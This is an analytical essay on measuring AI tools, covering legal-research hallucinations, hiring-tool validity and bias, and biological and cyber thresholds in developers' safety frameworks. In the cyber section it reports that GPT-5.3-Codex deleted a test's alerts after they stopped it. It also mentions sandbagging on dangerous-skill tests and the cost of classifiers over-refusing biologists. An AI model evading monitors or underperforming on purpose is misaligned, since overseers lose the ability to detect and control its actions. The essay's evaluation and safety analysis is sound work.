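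The products failed in different ways. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately. Westlaw's research tool answered 42 percent accurately and hallucinated almost twice as often as the other two products. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent of the questions. Its hallucination rate of about 17 percent is therefore misleadingly low, because more than two-fifths of its complete answers were false.

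Magesh and colleagues wrote questions to find the tools' weak points, so the range does not estimate how often they fail in ordinary use. They tested products from the first half of 2024, but the article appeared in a journal in 2025, so it is easy to mistake for a recent test. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the range in the present tense, as the rate at which such systems hallucinate. *Farris* cites the same article for the more modest point that tools from trusted companies can make mistakes, which is still true. Over two days in April 2026, courts issued three decisions about invented cases that Charlotin's database attributes to LexisNexis products or CoCounsel.

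Later tests of other products have been more favourable. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students complete six legal tasks, some with AI and some without. Students with Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources, worked much faster on most tasks and produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI. Students with o1-preview, a general-purpose model, also worked faster but produced more hallucinations. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published scores on about 200 legal research questions. Three legal tools and ChatGPT scored between 74 and 78 percent, and lawyers working without AI scored 69 percent. These tests did not include the products that Magesh and colleagues tested, so they don't measure how much those products have improved. But the results show that a firm that bans AI research tools because of *Mata* may be giving up a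 real benefit, since it could instead require its lawyers to open every source.

### Three claims about a hiring tool

Suppose the hospital that bought Larch also uses it to score 1,000 applications for care assistant jobs. A seller might describe such a tool as objective, accurate and unbiased. A buyer needs separate evidence on whether it ranks applicants consistently, whether its ranking predicts how well they will do the job, and whether it treats groups fairly.

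Consistency is the easiest to test. The hospital can submit the same applications twice, perhaps with a different layout, and compare the scores. If they differ a lot, the ranking cannot predict performance well. In standard test theory, a score's correlation with any other measure cannot exceed the square root of the correlation between repeated scores. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.) If Larch's two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.49, their correlation with job performance could be at most 0.7. But a tool can be perfectly consistent and still fail to predict performance, for example if it ranks applicants alphabetically.

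Evidence that a ranking predicts performance is called validity evidence. Under guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, an employer can provide it by comparing applicants' scores with their later performance, by showing that a test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist, or by showing that a test measures a trait the job requires. For Larch, comparing scores with later performance would be the most convincing, because a résumé is not a sample of a care assistant's work.

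A seller might instead report that its tool agrees with experienced recruiters 95 percent of the time. That shows that the tool can imitate recruiters, including their mistakes, but not whether the people they chose did the job well.

### What a modest correlation means for applicants

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants would be strong care assistants, and the hospital shortlists the 200 with the highest scores. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the correlation between them determines how many strong applicants reach the shortlist. For comparison, *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) estimates average correlations with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions, and 0.19 for unstructured ones.

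| Accuracy of the shortlist | Correlation with performance | Strong applicants shortlisted | Strong applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 40 | 160 |
| An unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56 | 144 |
| Larch | 0.30 | 66 | 134 |
| A structured interview | 0.42 | 78 | 122 |

With a correlation of 0.3, Larch would help the hospital by raising the share of strong applicants on its shortlist from a fifth to a third. It would still reject 134 of the 200 strong applicants, all of whom a perfect ranking would have shortlisted. The hospital could be satisfied with the better shortlist despite these errors.

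The errors matter more when many employers use the same tool, because employers then no longer partly correct each other's errors by hiring people the others turned away. If ten hospitals made independent choices of this quality, a strong applicant with a one-in-three chance at each would have a 98 percent chance of reaching at least one shortlist. If all ten relied on the same Larch score, the chance would still be one in three.

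The hospital would also struggle to measure the correlation, because it learns how people perform only if it hires them. If it hires only from Larch's top 200, their scores will be similar, so a correlation of 0.3 among all applicants would shrink to about 0.15 among those 200. The hospital would need roughly 350 hires to have a good chance of distinguishing that from zero. With 30 hires, it might easily dismiss a useful tool or, because of a chance correlation, accept a worthless one.

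### Whether a system works and whether it is fair

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that people who study or regulate AI too often assume that it works, and debate how to make it ethical without first asking whether it provides any benefit. They used case studies of failures to build a taxonomy that covers impossible tasks, faulty engineering, breakdowns after deployment and false claims by sellers. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces the taxonomy and warns that even an informative test can miss some of these problems because they may appear only in real use.

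The argument is persuasive for hiring. A lottery would give every group the same chance of a shortlist place but would not help the hospital identify who can do the job. If Larch has no validity, adjusting its scores until each group passes at the same rate would make it fair but still useless, and the hospital would do better to stop using it.

Fairness is also hard to judge without validity evidence. US regulators have long treated a tool as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's (the four-fifths rule). Suppose half of the 1,000 applicants are over 40, and Larch shortlists 120 of the younger applicants and 80 of the older ones. The older group's rate is 16 percent, only 67 percent of the younger group's 24 percent, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule.

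Now suppose Larch shortlists 100 from each group, but its scores for older applicants are no better than chance, perhaps because it cannot interpret long careers. Larch passes the four-fifths rule, but if each group has 100 strong applicants, it shortlists 33 of the younger ones and only 20 of the older ones, a difference that selection rates alone don't show.

The same example complicates the claim that functionality comes first. Larch works on average but not for older applicants, so the hospital can't settle whether it works without also asking whom it works for. Selection rates are also available the day after the shortlist, while performance data may take a year. It therefore makes sense to check the rates immediately and stop using a tool that fails the check badly, as long as nobody treats passing as evidence that the tool works.

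### Workday in court and language models under audit

The best-known US lawsuit over a hiring tool, *Mobley v. Workday*, is about fairness. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued in California in 2023, claiming that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

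In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of people aged 40 and over whom the tools had screened out since September 2020. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. In July 2025 she extended the group to people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. None of these rulings decided whether the tools discriminate or examined whether they predict job performance.

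Researchers can test language models for bias without an employer's records by changing only the name on a résumé. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, had three models rank real résumés by how closely they matched job descriptions. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of comparisons, and women's names in only 11 percent. These percentages measure how often a difference was detectable, not how large it was.

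*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An and colleagues, 2025) tested five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by having them score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than comparable men, and Black men lower scores than comparable white men. With a fixed cutoff score, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. The two audits' results for women conflict, perhaps because one audit used models that measure how similar two texts are and the other used chatbots. An employer would therefore have to audit the specific model and instructions it uses. Both audits tested models that are now old, and neither measured whether the highest-scoring applicants would have done the job better.

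Recruiters also discriminate. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. This gap is similar to those An and colleagues found, though the studies measured different outcomes. An employer that rejects a biased model may return the decision to people who are just as biased.

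### Good tools declined and bad tools kept

If the hospital's recruiters choose applicants about as accurately as an unstructured interview would, then according to the table, out of every 1,000 applicants they would shortlist 56 strong ones, ten fewer than Larch. A manager who turned Larch down because it rejects two-thirds of strong applicants would keep a process that rejects 72 percent of them.

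Two studies describe employers who would have lost something by refusing a hiring tool. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a computer-scored test for low-skilled service jobs. Employees hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer. Managers could overrule the test, but the more often they did, the sooner their hires left. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with an AI voice agent or a human recruiter. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer and 17 percent more likely to be in the job a month later. How long people stay is an incomplete measure of how well they work, and the AI in the second study collected better information for recruiters but did not reject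 applicants unaided.

An employer that adopts a bad hiring tool may keep it for years, whereas a lawyer can find out in minutes whether a case exists, though it takes longer to work out whether the case supports the argument. Opposing counsel has a reason to check, and a judge who finds a fake can name the lawyer in a public ruling. Lawyers have continued to file invented cases since *Mata* because each of them has to do the checking, but courts know that *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the cases in the *Mata* brief, is invented.

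An applicant whom Larch wrongly rejects normally never learns the score, or even that there was one. Even with more than 100 rejections to compare, Mobley had to sue to find out how the software worked. The hospital sees only how the people it hires perform. If they do well, it will probably credit Larch, although the people it turned away might have done better.

The hospital could learn more by interviewing a random 50 of the 800 rejected applicants along with the shortlist, without telling the interviewers which group each applicant came from. If Larch's correlation with performance is 0.3, about eight of the 50 should be strong applicants, compared with 16 or 17 in a random 50 from the shortlist. If the interviewers rate the two groups equally highly, Larch is probably adding little. The interviewers will misjudge some people, so the hospital should also hire a few of the 50 and compare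 their work with that of shortlisted hires a year later. This requires 50 extra interviews, and some of the people interviewed will get jobs they would have missed if the hospital had relied on Larch.

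## Biological weapons thresholds and the cost of a missed capability

AI developers cannot directly test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because they cannot let anyone try. An employer who doubts a hiring tool, by contrast, can hire a few of the people it rejected and see how they do. Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that nobody can test biology from end to end. Developers instead test for abilities that a dangerous model would need, and decide in advance which safeguards they will add if the results look bad.

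### From a scenario to a safeguard

Anthropic calls its hazard thresholds and the safeguards tied to them if-then commitments. To write one, Larch's developer would start with a scenario, as Google DeepMind does. The scenario might be a science graduate with no laboratory experience trying to produce a known pathogen. The safety team would ask where the graduate would get stuck without AI, and set its threshold at a model that significantly raises the chance of getting past those points. It cannot measure that chance directly, so it would use proxies, such as a written test on troubleshooting failed experiments.

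The team then needs an alert level. If trained virologists average 40 percent on the written test, a model that scores 40 might be able to stand in for the mentor the graduate lacks. The team might set the alert at 30 percent, because better prompts could add five points and the next version of Larch another five before anyone repeats the test. At a score of 31, the team would have to run more expensive tests or add safeguards straight away, even though the score would not show that Larch is dangerous.

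*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) recommends such safety margins, but it is hard to say how wide they should be. Anthropic's original policy called for a buffer based on a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its methods could not confidently predict what would happen within that buffer, according to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques.

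The link between a proxy score and the real danger is partly guesswork too. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, OpenAI once had experts grade people's written answers to biology tasks and treated a score of 8 out of 10 as concerning. The researchers acknowledged choosing that threshold fairly arbitrarily.

### The rules of three developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its thresholds for dangers that meet five conditions, and biological and chemical weapons qualify. The capability must have a plausible path to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Tests must be able to track the capability, and at least one scenario must involve harm that severe. The harm must also be beyond what people could do with older tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

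Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's framework each set two chemical and biological thresholds. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets one, with early-warning tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches it.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage. | The model can replace a world-leading specialist, so that a well-funded team could develop a new weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse. | At the lower threshold, it blocks dangerous exchanges, vets users who need exemptions and protects the model from theft. At the higher one, it extends protections at least as strong to more uses. |
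| **OpenAI** | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats ("High"). | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without a human ("Critical"). | At High, it adds safeguards before release. At Critical, it halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards. |
| **Google DeepMind** | The model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. | None | An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. General release requires a reviewed argument that the model is safe. |

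OpenAI measures a model's help relative to the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's higher threshold uses as its baseline a world where the best AI models are those from 2023. The fixed dates matter because if each developer compared its new model with its rivals' current ones, every model might appear to add almost nothing, even if together they had made weapons much easier to build.

Other parts of the rules are vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the High threshold could mean enabling one novice in ten thousand or all of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Totals ranged from 8 to 34 percent, and no company reached 25 percent for defining how much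 risk it would tolerate. The scores cover only the written frameworks, which may differ from what the companies do and have changed since. Anthropic's 2026 version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to carrying out alone. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework.

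### Acting when tests cannot rule a capability out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The company said it could no longer clearly rule out that its model crossed its biological threshold, as it had been able to do for every earlier model, though it had not established that Opus 4 did cross it. The protections followed a plan from October 2024 and included limits on who could use the model without restrictions, classifiers (separate programs that scan questions and answers and block dangerous ones), slower monitoring of finished conversations, and a procedure for closing loopholes that users discovered.

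Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI too lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm, and called the decision a precaution. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI later took the same approach to a model's hacking skills.

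Taken literally, the rule would cover every model, since no test can prove that a capability is absent. Developers cleared earlier models because those models failed tests that a dangerous one would probably have passed. Developers could no longer make that argument once models began to pass, but Planned Obsolescence points out that experts could still disagree about whether the tests were hard enough for a pass to indicate danger.

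Passing a written virology test may be only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose, as before, that one model in ten is dangerous. Dangerous models pass the test 98 percent of the time, but so do 60 percent of harmless ones, because knowing the answers is not enough to guide a novice through an experiment. A failed test then lowers the probability of danger from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent, which meets the safety team's 1 percent standard. A passed test raises it only to about 15 percent, but that is far above the standard, so the team should add the safeguards.

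"Cannot rule out" is therefore a sensible rule if it means that the probability that a model has the capability is still above a standard based on the harm each kind of error would do. That standard is rarely specified in the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that it is mostly described with words such as "severe" or "acceptable", so outsiders cannot tell whether a company acted at a probability of 15 percent or 2 percent.

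In 2026, Anthropic reached a firmer conclusion about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *CB Threat Models*, which summarises the company's assessment, reports that the model had probably crossed the lower threshold and could save even experts substantial time. This does not show that Opus 4 had crossed it a year earlier, so the precaution of May 2025 may have been a false alarm. If so, it did fairly little harm, because Anthropic soon needed the same safeguards and by then had been running them for months.

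The higher threshold is harder to judge. In its June 2026 system card, which reports its tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed that threshold. Anthropic had changed the threshold's wording two weeks earlier. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes a shift from a model that helps moderately resourced teams with expert backing to one that can replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic published the change and calls it a clarification. But under the old wording, it would arguably have been harder to conclude that a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers was below the threshold, so the conclusion about Mythos 5 partly reflects the new wording.

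### SecureBio's ranking of the evidence

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, tests AI models for biological risk, sometimes for the companies that build them. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks four kinds of evidence that AI makes biological attacks more likely. Arguments from first principles are the weakest. Tests of models on computers are stronger, and trials in which people do laboratory work with and without AI are stronger still. An actual attack or near miss would be the most convincing, though even then investigators might struggle to show that the attacker could not have managed without AI.

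Cost explains why developers rely so much on computer tests. A test costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to write and much less to run again on the next model, while a large enough laboratory trial costs millions. SecureBio accepts that weak elicitation and leaked answers can distort scores, and that a company might even train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous skills while those skills kept improving. It still thinks a low score is good evidence against the corresponding danger if testers tried hard to draw out the model's abilities.

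The case for caution is that wrongly clearing a model could lead to mass deaths, whereas wrongly suspecting one leads to needless restrictions. Waiting for better evidence carries the same risk, because the best evidence would be an attack. Drug regulators can demand more certainty because a mistaken decision about one medicine does limited harm.

Experts have underestimated how fast AI models were improving on biology tests. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The typical specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult written questions about laboratory problems. Most expected AI to reach that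 level after 2030, but follow-up testing with SecureBio suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

A developer that had scheduled its safeguards by those forecasts would have introduced them at least five years after models reached the predicted result on the test. This doesn't establish whether the safeguards would also have come after the danger arose. A laboratory trial that summer gave novices access to several models, including o3.

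### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using AI beforehand. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

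The participants had five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using only safe materials. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

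| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Forecasters' prediction for the core tasks | 27% | 12% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but there were only nine successes in total, too few to show whether AI helped or hurt. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

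Other results favour AI. People who used it finished growing their cells about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. The difference in success rates on that task just missed statistical significance, though it was significant among those who attended nearly all the sessions. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, 21 of the steps were each reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the other group.

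To use more of the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This figure should not be multiplied by itself for each step towards a weapon, because the same model gives a ratio of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together.

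Hong and colleagues reasonably call this a modest benefit and conclude that AI did not substantially increase how many novices completed complex procedures. But the interval includes effects large enough to worry a safety team. If the estimate roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which is consistent with the published figures, there is about a 13 percent chance that AI more than doubled success at a typical task and about a 1 percent chance that it more than tripled it. A safety team that regards a doubling as dangerous would keep its safeguards if it acts on a 1 percent chance of danger, but would drop them if it acts only when danger is more likely than not.

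The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a working laboratory and did not have to obtain materials secretly or join the stages into one project. But they could not study the tasks at home, ask another person for help or continue after eight weeks. SecureBio also expects the first AI-assisted attackers to be people who could almost have succeeded without AI, and this trial excluded anyone with much relevant experience.

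### What the trial says about later models

A trial that finds substantial uplift remains useful because later models will presumably help at least as much, but a finding of little uplift becomes outdated sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks before this trial ended, and by the autumn of 2026 much stronger models had replaced all those in the study. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that AI could do, especially once someone adds tools that make it easier to use or that automate laboratory work.

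SecureBio suggests looking at why the participants failed and testing whether newer models would have helped them overcome those problems. In the DNA task, the models often recommended wrong sequences and materials. Testers could put the same questions to a new model. If it answered correctly, the testers would have some reason to expect more uplift, but they would still need to guess how many people would act on the answers.

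Better AI answers may not help with every problem. Both groups said YouTube was the most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and two-fifths of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. A newer model might help those people only if it also monitored their work or prompted them when to show it.

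Specialists and experienced forecasters made the forecasts in the last row of the table. They expected AI to more than double the success rate, and were too optimistic about both groups. Together with the virology survey, this suggests that models passed written tests sooner than experts expected, but helped beginners in the lab less than expected. Two surveys are limited evidence, but they are a reason not to correct every forecast about biology in the same direction.

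### Skill, materials and intent

Sceptics think that the tests leave out most of what stops an attack. Planned Obsolescence notes that someone who has never used a pipette may contaminate a sample even with perfect instructions, and that learning lab skills usually takes months beside an experienced scientist. Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, observes that an attacker also needs DNA, equipment and somewhere to work, and writes in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) that AI has not yet removed those barriers.

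Few people have both the skill and the desire to carry out a biological attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences. Yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

That record is reassuring about the people who have the skill now, but less so if AI gives the skill to many more. Suppose one skilled person in a million would attempt an attack. Among the 250,000 people who earned such doctorates over 25 years, there would be a 78 percent chance of no attempt. If AI gave 100 million people the same skill, the expected number of attempts would be 100. The sceptics' strongest argument is therefore the one about skill, and the laboratory trial supports it for the models of mid-2025.

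Tests can also understate the danger because of what they leave out. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that researchers understand less about the operational side of an attack than about laboratory work. General-purpose AI already does planning and logistics well, and a test of virology questions would not measure those skills.

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists have reached no consensus on the level of risk. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70 percent thought AI was already meaningfully raising the risk of biological weapons or would do so within two to three years. The survey shows how seriously these experts take the danger, but it is weaker evidence of the danger's size than the trial is.

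### What false alarms cost

Much of the knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people develop vaccines and treatments, so safeguards mostly burden researchers. Because attackers are rare, most of the questions that even an accurate classifier blocks will be legitimate. Suppose that 100 of 10 million biology questions come from would-be attackers, and that the classifier blocks 95 percent of those and only 1 percent of the rest. It blocks 95 dangerous questions and about 100,000 harmless ones. If the developer vets researchers and exempts nine in ten of the harmless questions, the number of harmless questions blocked falls to about 10,000.

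The available refusal rates are for users in general. When Anthropic tested an early version of its classifiers on ordinary traffic in 2025, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. The increase may have been much larger for biologists. If biology made up 1 percent of the traffic and accounted for all the extra refusals, the classifiers would have blocked 38 percent of biology conversations. A developer that wants to know how much harm its false alarms cause needs to publish the refusal rate for working biologists.

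Some restrictions go well beyond occasional refusals. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's Fable passes most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. Researchers still get an answer, but lose whatever Fable would have added. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all run programmes that give vetted users access to more advanced capabilities. These should help large drug companies, which already have procedures for handling dangerous material, more than students or small laboratories with no institution to vouch for them.

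Vetting does not settle every case either. Bettelheim and Owens describe five cases in which Anthropic stopped people from using its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons. Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more potent to study them. Anthropic admitted that intent is hard to judge and said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat. Some of the work may have been legitimate, in which case the company blocked the sort of research that can help prevent a pandemic.

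The survey by the Forecasting Research Institute allows a rough comparison of the two errors. The specialists it surveyed thought that a sufficiently capable AI would raise the annual risk of a major epidemic by 1.2 percentage points. If such an epidemic killed 100,000 people, safeguards that prevented the whole increase would save an average of 1,200 lives a year. Suppose the safeguards also delayed a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year by one week. The delay would cause about 190 deaths, whether or not the model was dangerous. The safeguards would then be worth having only if the probability that the model is dangerous were above 16 percent. That threshold falls to 2.3 percent if the delay is one day, or to 1.6 percent if the delay is still a week but the epidemic kills a million people.

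SecureBio's claim that missing a capability does far more harm than overestimating one holds in all three versions, but the standard varies tenfold across them. The delay to medical research affects the answer as much as the size of the epidemic does, and developers are much better placed to measure the delay.

Panjabi would tie each response to a sign agreed in advance. In 2023, a strain of bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia, and the national security adviser asked Panjabi whether to brief the president immediately. He advised waiting, because his team had already chosen sustained spread between people as its trigger, and data from nearby hospitals showed no unusual rise in cases. For AI, he proposes watching for evidence that someone without advanced expertise has used it to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgement, rather than for a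 model answering a dangerous question.

Such a trigger comes too late for introducing classifiers, which developers can adjust or switch off if they prove unnecessary. It suits more restrictive steps, such as withholding a model from biologists altogether. Planned Obsolescence proposes a trial that could justify those steps, in which beginners with $50,000 each and a basic laboratory try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half of them would use AI. The developers and their critics would have to agree beforehand on how many successes should count as alarming.

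## Cyber capability thresholds and the cost of late recognition

A developer can test whether a model can break into a computer network by building an imitation network, telling the model to attack it, and checking whether the model reaches a file that only a successful intruder could read. If the attack fails, the developer can reset the network and try again. This doesn't require recruiting beginners, unlike the biology trial, which took 153 people and eight weeks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs many such tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of February 2026.

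Defenders also need the dangerous skill more directly in cybersecurity than in biology. A vaccine researcher and an attacker share some knowledge but do different work, whereas a security engineer and an attacker may both look for a flaw in a program and prove that it can be exploited. The engineer then repairs the flaw, and attackers can no longer use it on systems where the repair is installed. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could come from a defender or an attacker.

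Estimates of cyber capability fell behind actual capability within months, even though cheap tests and visible results should make them easier to keep accurate than estimates about biology.

### How the estimates fell behind

AISI measures cyber ability by how long a model's tasks would take human experts, as METR does for software, and requires an 80 percent success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. It then tested Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both did much better than either trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

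Going from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, which is two years at the November estimate of the doubling rate and 14 months at the February estimate. A government that scheduled its defences using the November estimate would therefore be ten months late if the February estimate is right, and later still if the two newest models mark a faster trend. AISI says it is too early to know whether they do.

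The estimates have several weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, so the tests can no longer measure the limits of these models' abilities. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, but leaving out one model at a time cannot reveal an error that affects every model.

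AISI knowingly underestimates models' cyber capability by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so that it can compare new models with old ones. Newer models benefit most from a larger budget, so the limit understates their capability most and probably makes progress look slower than it is. The limit is reasonable for measuring a consistent trend, but a safety team setting a hazard threshold should look at results without it, which are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon from them.

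### A network that nobody defends

AISI also tests models on longer attacks. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

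With only ten attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 9 to 61 percent for three successes and 30 to 85 percent for six, so these results alone don't prove that the later version of Mythos Preview was better. However, the later version also finished a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never finished that network.

Some sceptics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), they noted that GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but not to think that either model was weak, since both were far above AISI's trend.

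Ten attempts would raise a 30 percent chance of success to 97 percent, but in a real network a failed attempt may alert someone. AISI's networks have no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts inside the network, so the test does not cover breaking in. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has access.

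One of OpenAI's tests, which temporarily locks a model out if it triggers too many alerts, suggests how much defences matter. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, reached its target but set off so many alerts that the test stopped it. The model then found a mistake in the test's set-up that let it delete the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model failed. The defences therefore worked against this model only once OpenAI had set them up correctly, and real networks contain mistakes too.

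AISI's success rates are probably too high as a forecast for attacks on a well-defended bank. But they may be too low for attacks on a small firm with no security staff, because Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

OpenAI's framework has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines High as removing the bottlenecks that keep cyberattacks small, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

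In November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below its High threshold for cybersecurity capability but expected models to cross it soon. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that Astra, then unreleased, might be Critical, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it was. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a specialised security model received the same rating in November.

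| Date in 2026 | Classification | Evidence | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex: High, as a precaution | It reached the alert level on three sets of tests. | The model refuses harmful requests, and monitors watch accounts. People who often use the riskier functions must verify their identity. |
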